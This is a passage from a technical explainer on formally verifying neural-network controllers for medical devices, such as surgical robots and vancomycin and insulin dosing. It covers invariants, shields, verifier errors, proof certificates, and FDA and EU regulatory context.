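Lin's group tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and a rover, each over a fixed period. Solvers of this kind usually store the value on a grid over all the state variables, so each additional variable multiplies the computation. This is a serious obstacle for soft-tissue models, which can have thousands of variables.

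### Conditions that no step can break

In the path-following example, the zonotope calculation showed that any deviation within ±1 mm leads to one within ±0.55 mm one step later. Since the new range lies inside the old one, the deviation will stay within ±1 mm forever, and we don't need to compute a second step. "The deviation is at most 1 mm" is an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true after every further step.

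An invariant proves safety if it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and no unsafe state satisfies it. Because the second condition concerns a single step, the proof can cover unlimited time without accumulating errors.

For the vessel wall, the invariant is that the tip stays at least 2 mm away. If T is the time between readings, the tip advances by T·f(d) before the next one, so the network f has to satisfy d − T·f(d) ≥ 2. This rearranges to

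for all d ≥ 2: f(d) ≤ (d − 2)/T,

which is a property of the network alone, and an ordinary verifier can check it. The toy controller passes for T = 1 second and fails for T = 1.5 seconds, the delay that earlier let the tip come within 1 mm of the wall.

Daggitt and colleagues express the same division of work for systems in general. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the physical world and Φ the safety requirement. The proof then has two parts:

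ψ(N),  and  for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A verifier proves the first part, ψ(N), by examining the network's weights. A person proves the second part with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a written proof. The second part applies to any function with the property ψ, so it remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the network, and the verifier only has to check ψ(N) again.

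Finding an invariant is often the hardest part, and a plausible one may fail. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 mm and a heartbeat can push the wall 0.3 mm towards the tip between readings. At a reading of 2.5 mm or less, the tip may be exactly 2 mm from the wall, so the network must command a retreat speed of at least 0.3/T. The toy controller never retreats, so no verifier could prove the property for it. Its designers would have to retrain it or keep the tip further away.

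A barrier function turns an invariant into a formula for continuous motion. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the permitted region and negative outside it. If the closed loop always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh for some fixed γ > 0,

then h can fall only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the state never crosses the boundary. For the vessel wall, h = d − 2, and the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 2). *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* uses this approach for surgery on a beating heart, and finds the control law and the barrier function together so that the tool stays within an allowed distance and orientation of the heart. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a project report from Aalborg University, describes barrier-based controllers running on a first-generation da Vinci robot. In both, the guarantee comes from control theory rather than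 from an analysis of a neural network.

Developers can also train a second network to serve as the barrier function when they can't find a formula. Daggitt and colleagues point out that this network then needs verification too.

### The skull-base robot

The skull-base proof is an early example of what an invariant can show about a surgical robot, although the robot's controller contains no neural network. Before the operation, the surgeon sets flat boundaries around the surgical site. During the operation, the robot and the surgeon hold the tool together, and the controller converts the force of the surgeon's hand into movement. The tool moves freely when it is farther than a distance D from every boundary. Within D of a boundary, the controller subtracts a fraction of the motion towards it, and this fraction rises from zero at distance D to one at the boundary.

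*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) first proved that this works for a single boundary if the controller reacts instantly. But the real controller can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, and a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone in that time. If the zone were 1 mm wide, the tool would have to move at about 55 mm/s to cross it. Whether this can happen in practice depends on the zone's width, D, and the robot's top speed.

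The other fault appears in corners. Suppose two boundaries meet at 60 degrees and the surgeon slides the tool along the first into the corner at 10 mm/s. Cancelling the motion towards the second boundary leaves the tool moving at 5 mm/s, with a component of 4.3 mm/s through the first. Cancelling that leaves 2.5 mm/s, with a component of 2.2 mm/s through the second. Each correction partly undoes the other, and the tool can slip out through the edge where the boundaries meet.

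The developers had tested the robot extensively, including on cadavers, according to Medical Xpress' *Technique finds software bugs in surgical robots* (2013). Kouskoulas and colleagues report that the designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. The proof attempt showed that the irregularity was dangerous, and exactly when.

The redesigned controller predicts the tool's path over the next interval and, if necessary, multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1. This can slow the tool but cannot turn it towards another boundary, so the corrections no longer conflict. The proof covers any number of flat boundaries at any angle and splits into 140 main cases. It has 156,024 steps, which a laptop checked in 70 minutes. The model simplifies the robot by using a constant factor to convert force into speed, although the real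 factor changes with the force, and by assuming that the force changes at a constant rate within each interval.

### VerSAILLE

André Platzer, one of the researchers behind the skull-base proof, later helped to extend this kind of reasoning to neural networks. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their method VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that states which commands are allowed in each state without choosing among them. The method works as follows:

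1. Prove with the proof assistant KeYmaera X that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. This proof includes an invariant.
2. Derive a formula from the envelope that says whether a given command is allowed in a given state.
3. Have a verifier prove that, in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's command satisfies the formula.

The safety guarantee for the envelope then also applies to the network. Engineers can still train the network for other aims within the envelope, such as smooth movement, and they can reuse envelopes that others have proved safe.

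Many envelopes are nonlinear, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Suppose an instrument moves at speed v, needs T seconds to react and can slow down by at most B. To stop at least 2 mm from the wall, it must satisfy

vT + v²/(2B) ≤ d − 2.

With T = 0.1 s and B = 50 mm/s², it needs 0.75 mm to stop from 5 mm/s but 2 mm from 10 mm/s. Teuber and colleagues handle the squared term by splitting such a question into linear ones that existing verifiers can answer. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the regions with counterexamples in others. None of their case studies, which also cover adaptive cruise control and steering, involves a medical device.

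### An antibiotic dose that never exceeds a limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the division between network and plant to the dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The network takes five inputs (the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and sets a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

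The plant model treats the body as a single compartment, a volume Vd of fluid that the drug enters at a rate ka and leaves at a rate ke. A dose D taken t hours ago contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

This curve rises while the body absorbs the dose, peaks at t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke), and then falls. With the illustrative values ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour and Vd = 50 litres, it peaks after about 2.6 hours at 0.0155 mg/L for each milligram taken.

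The network must satisfy one condition. The present concentration c plus the peak of the new dose may not exceed the limit:

c + (peak per mg)·f(c, …) ≤ C_safe.

If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient is at 12 mg/L, the new dose may add at most 8 mg/L, so it may not exceed about 516 mg. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the old drug is leaving the blood while the concentration from the new dose is still rising. In this example, the total concentration would peak at about 17.7 mg/L.

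A typical verifier could not handle the exponentials, but ka, ke and Vd are fixed before the check runs, so the peak per milligram is a constant and the condition is linear. Marabou proves it for every concentration from 0 to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Within 1% of the limit, the dose must instead be below a tiny threshold, which the proof treats as zero.

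The proof assistant Rocq handles everything that involves time. A language called Vehicle generates both Marabou's queries and the corresponding assumption in Rocq from one specification. The Rocq proof, about 1,200 lines long in the version by Daggitt and colleagues, proceeds by induction over the doses:

- After the first dose, the concentration from that dose is at most its peak, which the network's condition keeps within the limit.
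- Suppose the total has stayed within the limit up to the moment of the next dose, when it is c. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, all earlier doses are past their peaks and their total can only fall. It therefore stays at or below c. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the network's condition says that the sum is within the limit.

The second step applies again after every further dose, so the proof covers treatment of any length. The next table shows an example in which the network always gives the largest dose allowed. It starts with no drug in the blood and uses the same values as before.

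| Time of dose | Concentration just before | Largest dose allowed | Highest concentration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 0 mg/L | 1,291 mg | 20.0 mg/L |
| 12 h | 8.6 mg/L | 733 mg | 18.2 mg/L |
| 24 h | 7.5 mg/L | 806 mg | 18.4 mg/L |

### Drug already in the blood

The main theorem allows any starting concentration up to the limit, but as written it does not fully account for the drug already in the patient. It uses the starting concentration only in the first dosing decision, and its total includes just the doses the controller has given.

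If a patient starts at 12 mg/L and receives 516 mg, the blood contains about 7.1 mg/L after 12 hours, with 3.5 mg/L from the dose and 3.6 mg/L from the drug already present. The theorem's total includes only the 3.5 mg/L from the dose. If the network received that figure, its condition would allow a second dose of about 1,068 mg, and the concentration would reach about 22 mg/L.

In a linear model such as this one, adding the curves of the separate doses gives exactly the concentration from those doses. The addition therefore provides no margin to absorb the difference, although Sirman and colleagues describe the total as an over-approximation.

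This gap in the theorem does not show that the controller is dangerous. In use, the network would presumably receive a measured concentration, which includes all the drug in the blood, and at 7.1 mg/L its condition allows only about 835 mg. The gap also looks simple to repair. Adding a term c₀·e^(−ke·t) for the starting concentration c₀ leaves the induction intact, since this term only falls. This repair would not cover a patient who had swallowed a dose an hour before the controller took over, because that dose would still be entering the blood.

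### From the model to a ward

The drug model is a larger obstacle to clinical use. It describes a drug that patients swallow, whereas nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* documents a two-compartment model for vancomycin infused into a vein. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a trial at Ghent University Hospital that gave the drug continuously. The induction mainly requires each dose's contribution to rise to one peak and then fall, so it could probably be adapted to separate infusions. Continuous infusion would need a different argument because it has no separate doses.

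The group trained the network on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a hand-written rule, and did not evaluate how well it treats anyone. The theorem does not show that the treatment works either, because it sets only an upper limit. A network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

Patients can also leave the verified region by getting better. A healthy white cell count may be well below 7,500, and the proof does not cover the network's decisions there. The developers could extend the region or stop the controller when a patient reaches the region's edge.

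### Insulin and the doses already given

With insulin, the danger is in the opposite direction, because an overdose makes the patient's glucose too low. Insulin also acts for hours after injection, so an invariant based on the glucose reading alone fails.

A deliberately simple model shows what the invariant has to include. Let g be the glucose level in mg/dL, a the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted, and s the fall in glucose that one unit causes. Suppose the level must never drop below 70. The condition

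g − s·a ≥ 70

says that the patient stays safe even after all the remaining insulin has acted. As insulin acts, g falls by s for every unit that a loses, so the left side does not change. A new dose u lowers it by s·u. The network therefore has to satisfy

u ≤ (g − s·a − 70)/s.

At a glucose level of 180, with 1.5 units still active and s = 40, the limit is 1.25 units. A rule that ignored the active insulin would allow 2.75 units, and the model's glucose level would eventually fall to 10, which would be fatal.

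The sensitivity s varies, for instance with exercise. If it can be anywhere from 40 to 60, the condition has to hold at 60, which lowers the limit to 0.33 units. A proof that covers every plausible sensitivity may therefore force the controller to leave glucose high much of the time. Reachability analysis can use a more detailed model with meals and absorption delays, and a day at five-minute intervals is only 288 steps. The analysis would still have to cover the same range of sensitivities, and analyzing one day would not show that the patient is safe the next day.

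### Overriding the network

Engineers can also enforce a condition while the device runs, with a separate program like the one suggested for the gallbladder robot SRT-H. Such a program, called a shield, replaces any unsafe command. For the vessel wall, it can be a single line:

v = min(f(d), (d − 2)/T).

The resulting speed satisfies the condition that preserves the 2 mm distance, whatever the network f commands. The same approach works for vancomycin if the pump caps each dose at (C_safe − c) divided by the peak per milligram. The Rocq proof then applies unchanged, because it holds for any function that satisfies the condition, and a capped network satisfies it even if its weights are random. The redesigned skull-base controller already limits the surgeon's force in the same way. The formula that VerSAILLE derives from an envelope can also serve as a shield.

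Where no such formula exists, the device can predict whether it might enter an unsafe state. In a simulation in *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a small wheeled robot computed the set of states it could reach every 0.2 seconds and switched to a backup controller whenever that set touched an obstacle. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings but also more false ones, because errors had more steps in which to grow. The backup was in control 27% of the time with 10 steps and 32% with 30 steps. The group assumed, but did not prove, that the backup was safe, and acknowledged that it could lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.

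In surgery, a safe backup may be hard to find. Stopping is reasonable for an instrument in open space, but a needle that stops inside a beating heart may tear it.

If three conditions hold, verifying the shield alone is enough to guarantee a given safety requirement, and a proof about the network's weights adds nothing to that guarantee. The shield must receive the state with an error no larger than the proof assumes. Every command must pass through the shield in time. The shield must also have at least one safe command available from every state that satisfies the invariant. For example, if the wall can move towards the tip, the shield must be able to order a retreat.

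If a second network locates the bile duct or another structure for the shield, the guarantee still depends on that network. Requirements the shield cannot check depend on the controlling network. For example, a dose cap cannot correct a network that gives too little. If a network outputs 800 mg whenever the cap is 516 mg, the cap in effect determines the dose, although nobody designed it to treat an infection.

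## What can still be wrong when a proof succeeds?

Even when a proof succeeds for a dose cap like the one for vancomycin, the patient can still be at risk if the limit is wrong, the verifier's answer is incorrect, the pump runs a different network from the one the verifier analysed, or the patient's body doesn't behave like the model.

### The wrong property

An input region can leave out real patients. The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues, for example, does not cover a patient who is 17 years old or weighs 105 kg. Even wide ranges can exclude many patients when combined. If five measurements vary independently and each is in range for 95% of patients, all five are in range for only about 77%. A device can check every input against the verified range before each decision and hand over to a clinician when one falls outside.

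The permitted error ε can also be wrong if engineers choose it for convenience. The 2026 verification competition included a set of power-grid queries whose proposers adjusted the size of the input changes according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report the proposers' remark that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. This is reasonable for a competition, which needs queries of suitable difficulty, but a manufacturer that did the same would be choosing ε to suit the network instead of the sensor. Suppose a distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 mm and the verifier succeeds only up to 0.3 mm. The proof for 0.3 mm is correct, but it omits readings that the robot will receive. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the sensor's error and fixing ε before they run the verifier.

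Some harms are never written down as properties to verify. The vessel-wall property limits forward speed, but not how hard the instrument's jaws grip or how long a heated tip touches tissue. No verifier can detect this omission. The usual remedy is to draw up a list of hazards with surgeons and record whether a proof, a test or nothing covers each one.

A useless controller may also satisfy the property. The main safety definition in the vancomycin study requires only that some list of doses exists for which the concentration never exceeds the limit. A list of zeros meets this definition, whatever the network does. The theorem that Sirman and colleagues prove uses the network's own doses, but it also sets only an upper limit. A second property could require a minimum dose, for example at least 500 mg when a feverish patient has no drug in the blood. Engineers can also run the verifier on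 deliberately bad controllers, such as one that always outputs zero. If one passes every check, the list of properties is incomplete.

A proof can also succeed because the input region is empty. If an engineer swaps two limits and writes "m is at least 2.5 and at most 0", no reading satisfies the conditions, and the verifier correctly answers "unsat" for every network. A quick check is to remove the condition on the output and run the query again. The answer should be "sat", because any input in the region satisfies the remaining conditions.

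### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they contain bugs. Many also calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. Such rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can move a bound across a limit.

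The organisers of the 2026 competition counted answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Verifier | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 sets of queries |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image distortions, 3 on ACAS Xu |
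| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five verifiers, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. These figures include cases where a verifier reported a violation without valid evidence, so they are not counts of false proofs alone. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, and has since fixed it. False proofs are much more serious for patients because they may put a dangerous controller into use, while invalid counterexamples waste engineers' time.

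False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when two verifiers disagree, they check the counterexample from the one that reports a violation and side with that verifier only if the counterexample is valid. They don't penalise a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and answers "unsat" if no violation is possible within the extremes it finds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including nine in the cGAN set, where no other verifier had more than eight.

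Two sets of queries address this problem directly. One is SAT ReLU, the logic puzzles with known answers. The other is SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries from the α,β-CROWN team, some with counterexamples that the team hid from the usual search methods. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and PyRAT found seven. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the queries and vibecheck settled 53, but α,β-CROWN finished behind vibecheck because it received one penalty. The organisers plan to explore scoring verifiers against known answers where these exist.

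A manufacturer could run its own verifier on such sets of test queries, and could also try to prove the same property with two independently written verifiers. Neither step is conclusive, because the queries may miss the bug that matters, and verifiers that share code or methods may share mistakes.

### Proof certificates

An "unsat" answer, unlike a counterexample, is hard to confirm unless the verifier also produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Verifying the verifier itself is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), which describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms.

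The example network y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, shows what a certificate contains. Let p and q be the outputs of the two units, and suppose the verifier has found no input with a speed above 2.5 mm/s. If both units are on, the network satisfies five equations:

y − p − q = 0,  p − a = 0,  q − b = 0,  a − x₁ − x₂ = 0,  b − x₁ + x₂ = 0.

Adding them gives y − 2x₁ = 0. A counterexample would have y above 2.5, and x₁ is at most 1, so y − 2x₁ would be more than 0.5. Therefore no counterexample can exist in this case. The certificate records the multiplier for each equation before adding, which here is 1 for all five. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

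The other two cases work the same way. If a is positive and b is negative, q = 0 replaces the third equation, and the sum becomes y − x₁ − x₂ = 0, which is again impossible. If a is negative, p is zero, and the certificate also needs the fact that q is at most 2, which holds because b is at most 2. The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input and repeats the additions, but it doesn't have to find the cases or the multipliers.

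*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes this method for the verifier Marabou. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding has led Marabou to a wrong "unsat", the check fails and the user gets a warning. A check can also fail when the property is true but the recorded argument is flawed. Another solver may then supply a correct argument for the flawed part.

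The main drawback of certificates is their size. The example needs three cases, but a difficult proof can need an enormous number. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates use a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch off some of their faster methods to produce them. Removing facts that the verifier learned but did not need helps considerably. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

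The checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that could have rounding errors and bugs of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the underlying mathematics, including the use of Farkas' lemma. The new checker does not support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

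*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) makes a different compromise. It combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes its certificates in a standard format, Alethe, so that an existing program, Carcara, can check them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID. Over 99% of PICID's certificates passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its certificate indicated which steps might have caused the error.

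A certificate can also be incomplete. When PICID cannot confirm a step, it marks the step as a "hole", and a manufacturer should not accept a certificate with holes until another tool has filled them. PICID also simplifies the network and the property before it starts its proof, and the certificate does not cover this simplification. A bug there could produce a valid certificate for a slightly different network or property.

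Few verifiers produce certificates. NeuralSAT does, but its checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Checkable certificates for tools that give probabilistic guarantees, such as the conformal methods for medical images, would require formal libraries of probability theory. The competition's organisers list mandatory certificates for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal. A small ReLU controller for a surgical instrument or a pump could be a good early candidate for certificate checking, since its certificates may stay manageable.

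### A gap between two tools

Even when each tool works correctly, an error can go undetected when one tool passes its result to another. In the vancomycin study, the language Vehicle passes the network's property to the proof assistant Rocq as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. Rocq would therefore accept it even if the verifier Marabou had made a mistake or someone had verified an older version of the network.

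A proof can also succeed when the numbers supplied to it are wrong. The peak concentration contains exponentials that Vehicle cannot represent exactly, so a separate calculation supplies approximations, which must err toward a higher peak. The published explanation has this direction backwards. When the body absorbs the drug faster than it removes it, both factors in the formula for the concentration are positive, but Sirman and colleagues give them as negative and conclude that the approximation should be too low rather than too high.

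The error may be only in the explanation, and its effect would be negligible with enough decimal places. But with the illustrative values used earlier, rounding the peak from 0.0155 down to 0.015 mg/L per milligram would allow a first dose of 1,333 mg, which would raise the concentration to 20.6 mg/L instead of 20. A Rocq proof would expose the error if it proved how the approximations relate to the exact exponentials, but not if it assumed the relation.

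Certificates could close the gap. Other tools can already translate some of Alethe's rules into Rocq. If those include the rules that PICID needs, Rocq could check the statement about the network, and the axiom would become a theorem.

### Rounding and the 10⁻⁴ rule

Most verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but the device rounds. The order of additions affects the rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two processors.

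This caused trouble in earlier competitions, where the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions within a small tolerance. Suppose the query is whether the example network, whose true maximum is 2 mm/s, can output a speed of at least 2.00005 mm/s. One verifier correctly proves that no input produces that speed. Another returns the input (1, 0), whose output of exactly 2 is within 10⁻⁴ of the required speed. The organisers could have had to accept both answers, although they contradict each other.

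In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They ran each counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and checked the outputs against the original conditions. A counterexample counted as correct if its outputs met those conditions exactly. One that missed by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, because a genuine counterexample near the limit can produce slightly different outputs on another system. But the organisers no longer penalised a verifier that had proved the property on the basis of such a near miss. Because ONNX Runtime also rounds, the rule makes results reproducible but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically right.

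A speed error of 10⁻⁴ mm/s is harmless for a robot, and engineers can allow for it with a margin. If the clinical limit is 2.1 mm/s, they can prove a limit of 2 mm/s and leave 0.1 mm/s for rounding on the device. They still have to show that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. The margin does not protect against rounding errors inside the verifier. PyRAT is designed to account for these when it runs on an ordinary processor.

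### A different network on the device

Quantization changes a network more than ordinary rounding does. It stores the weights with fewer digits, often as 8-bit whole numbers, so that the network fits on a small chip. In the toy speed controller

v = max(0, d − 2) − max(0, d − 4),

the two terms cancel at large distances and keep the speed at 2 mm/s. If quantization turns the second weight from −1 into −0.99, the speed at 20 mm becomes 18 − 15.84 = 2.16 mm/s. The original network satisfies a limit of 2 mm/s, but the one on the device does not.

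The most direct remedy is to verify the quantized network. Newcomb and Ochoa also describe a study that analyses a network together with its quantized version, and another that treats every weight as uncertain within a known interval. If the second weight in the toy controller can vary from −1.01 to −0.99, the speed at 20 mm ranges from 1.84 to 2.16 mm/s. A proof for the whole interval would cover any rounding or hardware that keeps the weight inside it.

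Engineers may also change a network so that a verifier can handle it. For one set of competition queries about database software, the original system used a switch to choose between several small networks arranged in a tree. The proposers trained a single larger network instead, because verifiers could not easily handle the switch. A manufacturer that did this would have to install the replacement or prove that it behaves like the original.

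A change in preprocessing can make a verified network unsafe even if its weights are unchanged. Suppose a controller expects distances divided by 20 mm, but a new sensor's software divides them by 16 mm. A distance of 2.4 mm then reaches the network as 0.15, the value for 3 mm. The corrected toy controller, which should stop at 2.5 mm, instead moves forward at 0.5 mm/s. Vehicle reduces this risk by including the rescaling in the specification, so that engineers can write properties in clinical units. But it reads the rescaling figures from external files, so the proof applies only if the device uses the same figures.

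After retraining a network, engineers have to run the verifier again. To prevent mix-ups between network versions, they can compute a digital fingerprint of the network file and its rescaling figures and store it with the certificate. They can then program the device not to start if its files have a different fingerprint.

### When the body differs from the model

The vancomycin proof uses a fixed removal rate for each patient, so its conclusion can be false for a patient whose kidneys remove the drug more slowly, even though the proof contains no mistake. If they remove it half as fast as the model assumes, the largest first dose in the earlier example, 1,291 mg, takes the concentration to about 22 mg/L instead of 20.

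Engineers sometimes simplify the plant model further so that a verifier can use it. The competition's queries about drone stability replace the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them. A proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to bound how far it differs from the real drone.

Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) advocates building AI systems around a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof relative to that model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to obtain. On this view, strong guarantees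 about the physical world are out of reach because any error in the model carries over to the proof.

Advocates can answer that a model may include a range of possible values, so that the proof holds for any patient within that range. For vancomycin, allowing the removal rate to be as low as half the assumed value reduces the largest first dose only modestly, from 1,291 to about 1,171 mg, and covers many more patients. The device can also compare measured drug levels with the model's predictions during treatment. After a first dose of 1,291 mg, the model predicts 8.6 mg/L at 12 hours, whereas a patient with half the assumed removal rate would have 14.9 mg/L. A controller that detected the difference could stop and alert a doctor before the second dose.

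But that check would come too late for the first peak, which had already passed the limit. Wider ranges can also force much smaller doses, as in the insulin example. And a range covers only the quantities the engineers thought to include, so it does not help with an unexpected drug interaction.

Critics can also turn the argument about testing against proofs. If a proof is correct, the harm it rules out can occur only when one of its assumptions fails, so

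probability of that harm ≤ probability that an assumption fails.

A manufacturer relying on observation alone would need about three million patients without a failure to show that the assumptions fail for fewer than one patient in a million. Direct testing would require the same number.

A proof that depends on assumptions can still be useful, because assumptions are often easier to test than whole operations. A laboratory can measure a sensor's error thousands of times in a day, and the results remain valid when the manufacturer retrains the network. Testing a controller directly also relies on assumptions, such as that future patients will resemble those in the trial. With a proof, engineers at least have to write the assumptions down.

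The strength of each side's argument depends on the device. The skull-base robot works on rigid bone, within boundaries set by the surgeon. Its proof depends largely on the machine's reaction time and movement, which engineers can measure. The antibiotic controller depends on the patient's kidney function, which may change during treatment. The critics' objection is much stronger for this controller, and its proof needs wide safety margins and repeated blood tests to support a claim about patients.

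## What can such proofs offer the regulators of medical devices?

Regulators of medical devices have to decide whether a proof, its assumptions and the tests behind those assumptions are together good enough for patients. They judge a whole device for a stated use, so a proof about a network provides only part of the information they need.

### Verification and validation

In device regulation, verification means showing with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements. Validation means showing that the product meets its users' needs and works for its intended use. Evidence for verification can come from a test, an inspection or a calculation, so a formal proof is one form of such evidence.

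For the vessel-wall controller, verification means checking whether the network ever commands an advance at a reading of 2.5 mm or less, which a verifier may do in minutes. The verifier cannot determine whether 2 mm is the right distance, whether surgeons can still finish the operation when the instrument stops there, or whether fewer patients bleed. Those questions require validation. For example, a controller that never moves the instrument would pass verification but fail validation, because surgeons could not operate with it.

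The word "validation" causes confusion because machine learning developers use it for comparing and tuning models during development. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the FDA wants manufacturers to use the term only as US device regulations defined it. In the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), performance validation means confirming that a device's specifications fit its users' needs and that the device can consistently meet its performance requirements.

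Robustness involves both verification and validation. The FDA discusses it under validation and recommends that manufacturers assess how a model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. A proof of local robustness can supply part of that assessment, but only measurement can show how large the changes in real hospitals are.

### What the FDA asks for

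The FDA's draft guidance dates from January 2025 and is not binding. For performance validation, it recommends bench, animal or clinical studies, depending on the device, with a statistical plan that the manufacturer fixes in advance. The results should cover subgroups of patients and differences in equipment, such as the brand of camera. Formal proof is not among these recommendations, but manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law, and the FDA encourages them to discuss novel validation methods with it before they submit an application.

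Two other recommendations suit formal proof well. Manufacturers should describe any difference between the version of the model they tested and the one they release, which would reveal whether they quantized a network after proving something about it. They can also compare an AI-enabled device with an existing device that contains no AI, provided the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Attala and colleagues' method could support this because it compares a network-based controller with a conventional one.

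In the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the guidance on AI was on the second-priority list and the guidance on surgical robots was still "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising both is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The AI guidance may appear under a different title, because an executive order has federal agencies replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

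Industry and patient groups want the FDA to change its surgical-robot draft to address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answer on simulations could also matter for closed-loop proofs, which, like simulations, depend on a plant model. If the FDA sets out what makes a model of tissue or a robot arm credible, manufacturers could use the same evidence for both simulations and proofs.

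The FDA is considering a different approach for devices built on generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper treats testing every conceivable input as impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and explores an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. The device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance under clinical or similar conditions. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations.

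Assessing a device only by sampling its behaviour makes sense when its inputs are open-ended and nobody can write down an input region. But a verifier can cover the whole input region of a controller with ten bounded inputs, so regulators would lose useful evidence if they only sampled that controller's behaviour.

### Plans for future changes

A manufacturer that retrains a network may have to apply to the FDA again. To avoid this for foreseeable updates, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Under the final guidance of August 2025, the manufacturer can then make each change the plan covers without a new marketing application, though some changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

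Such a plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and checking them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them before the first update. A formal property can serve as one of these criteria because it is precise, does not depend on a particular network's weights, and can be written before anyone trains the next version.

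### European law and international standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation legally requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, verification and validation, but it does not prescribe a verification method. The state of the art changes over time, so if proofs for small controllers become routine, the organisations that assess devices in Europe could start to ask why a manufacturer has not supplied one, even if the law stays the same.

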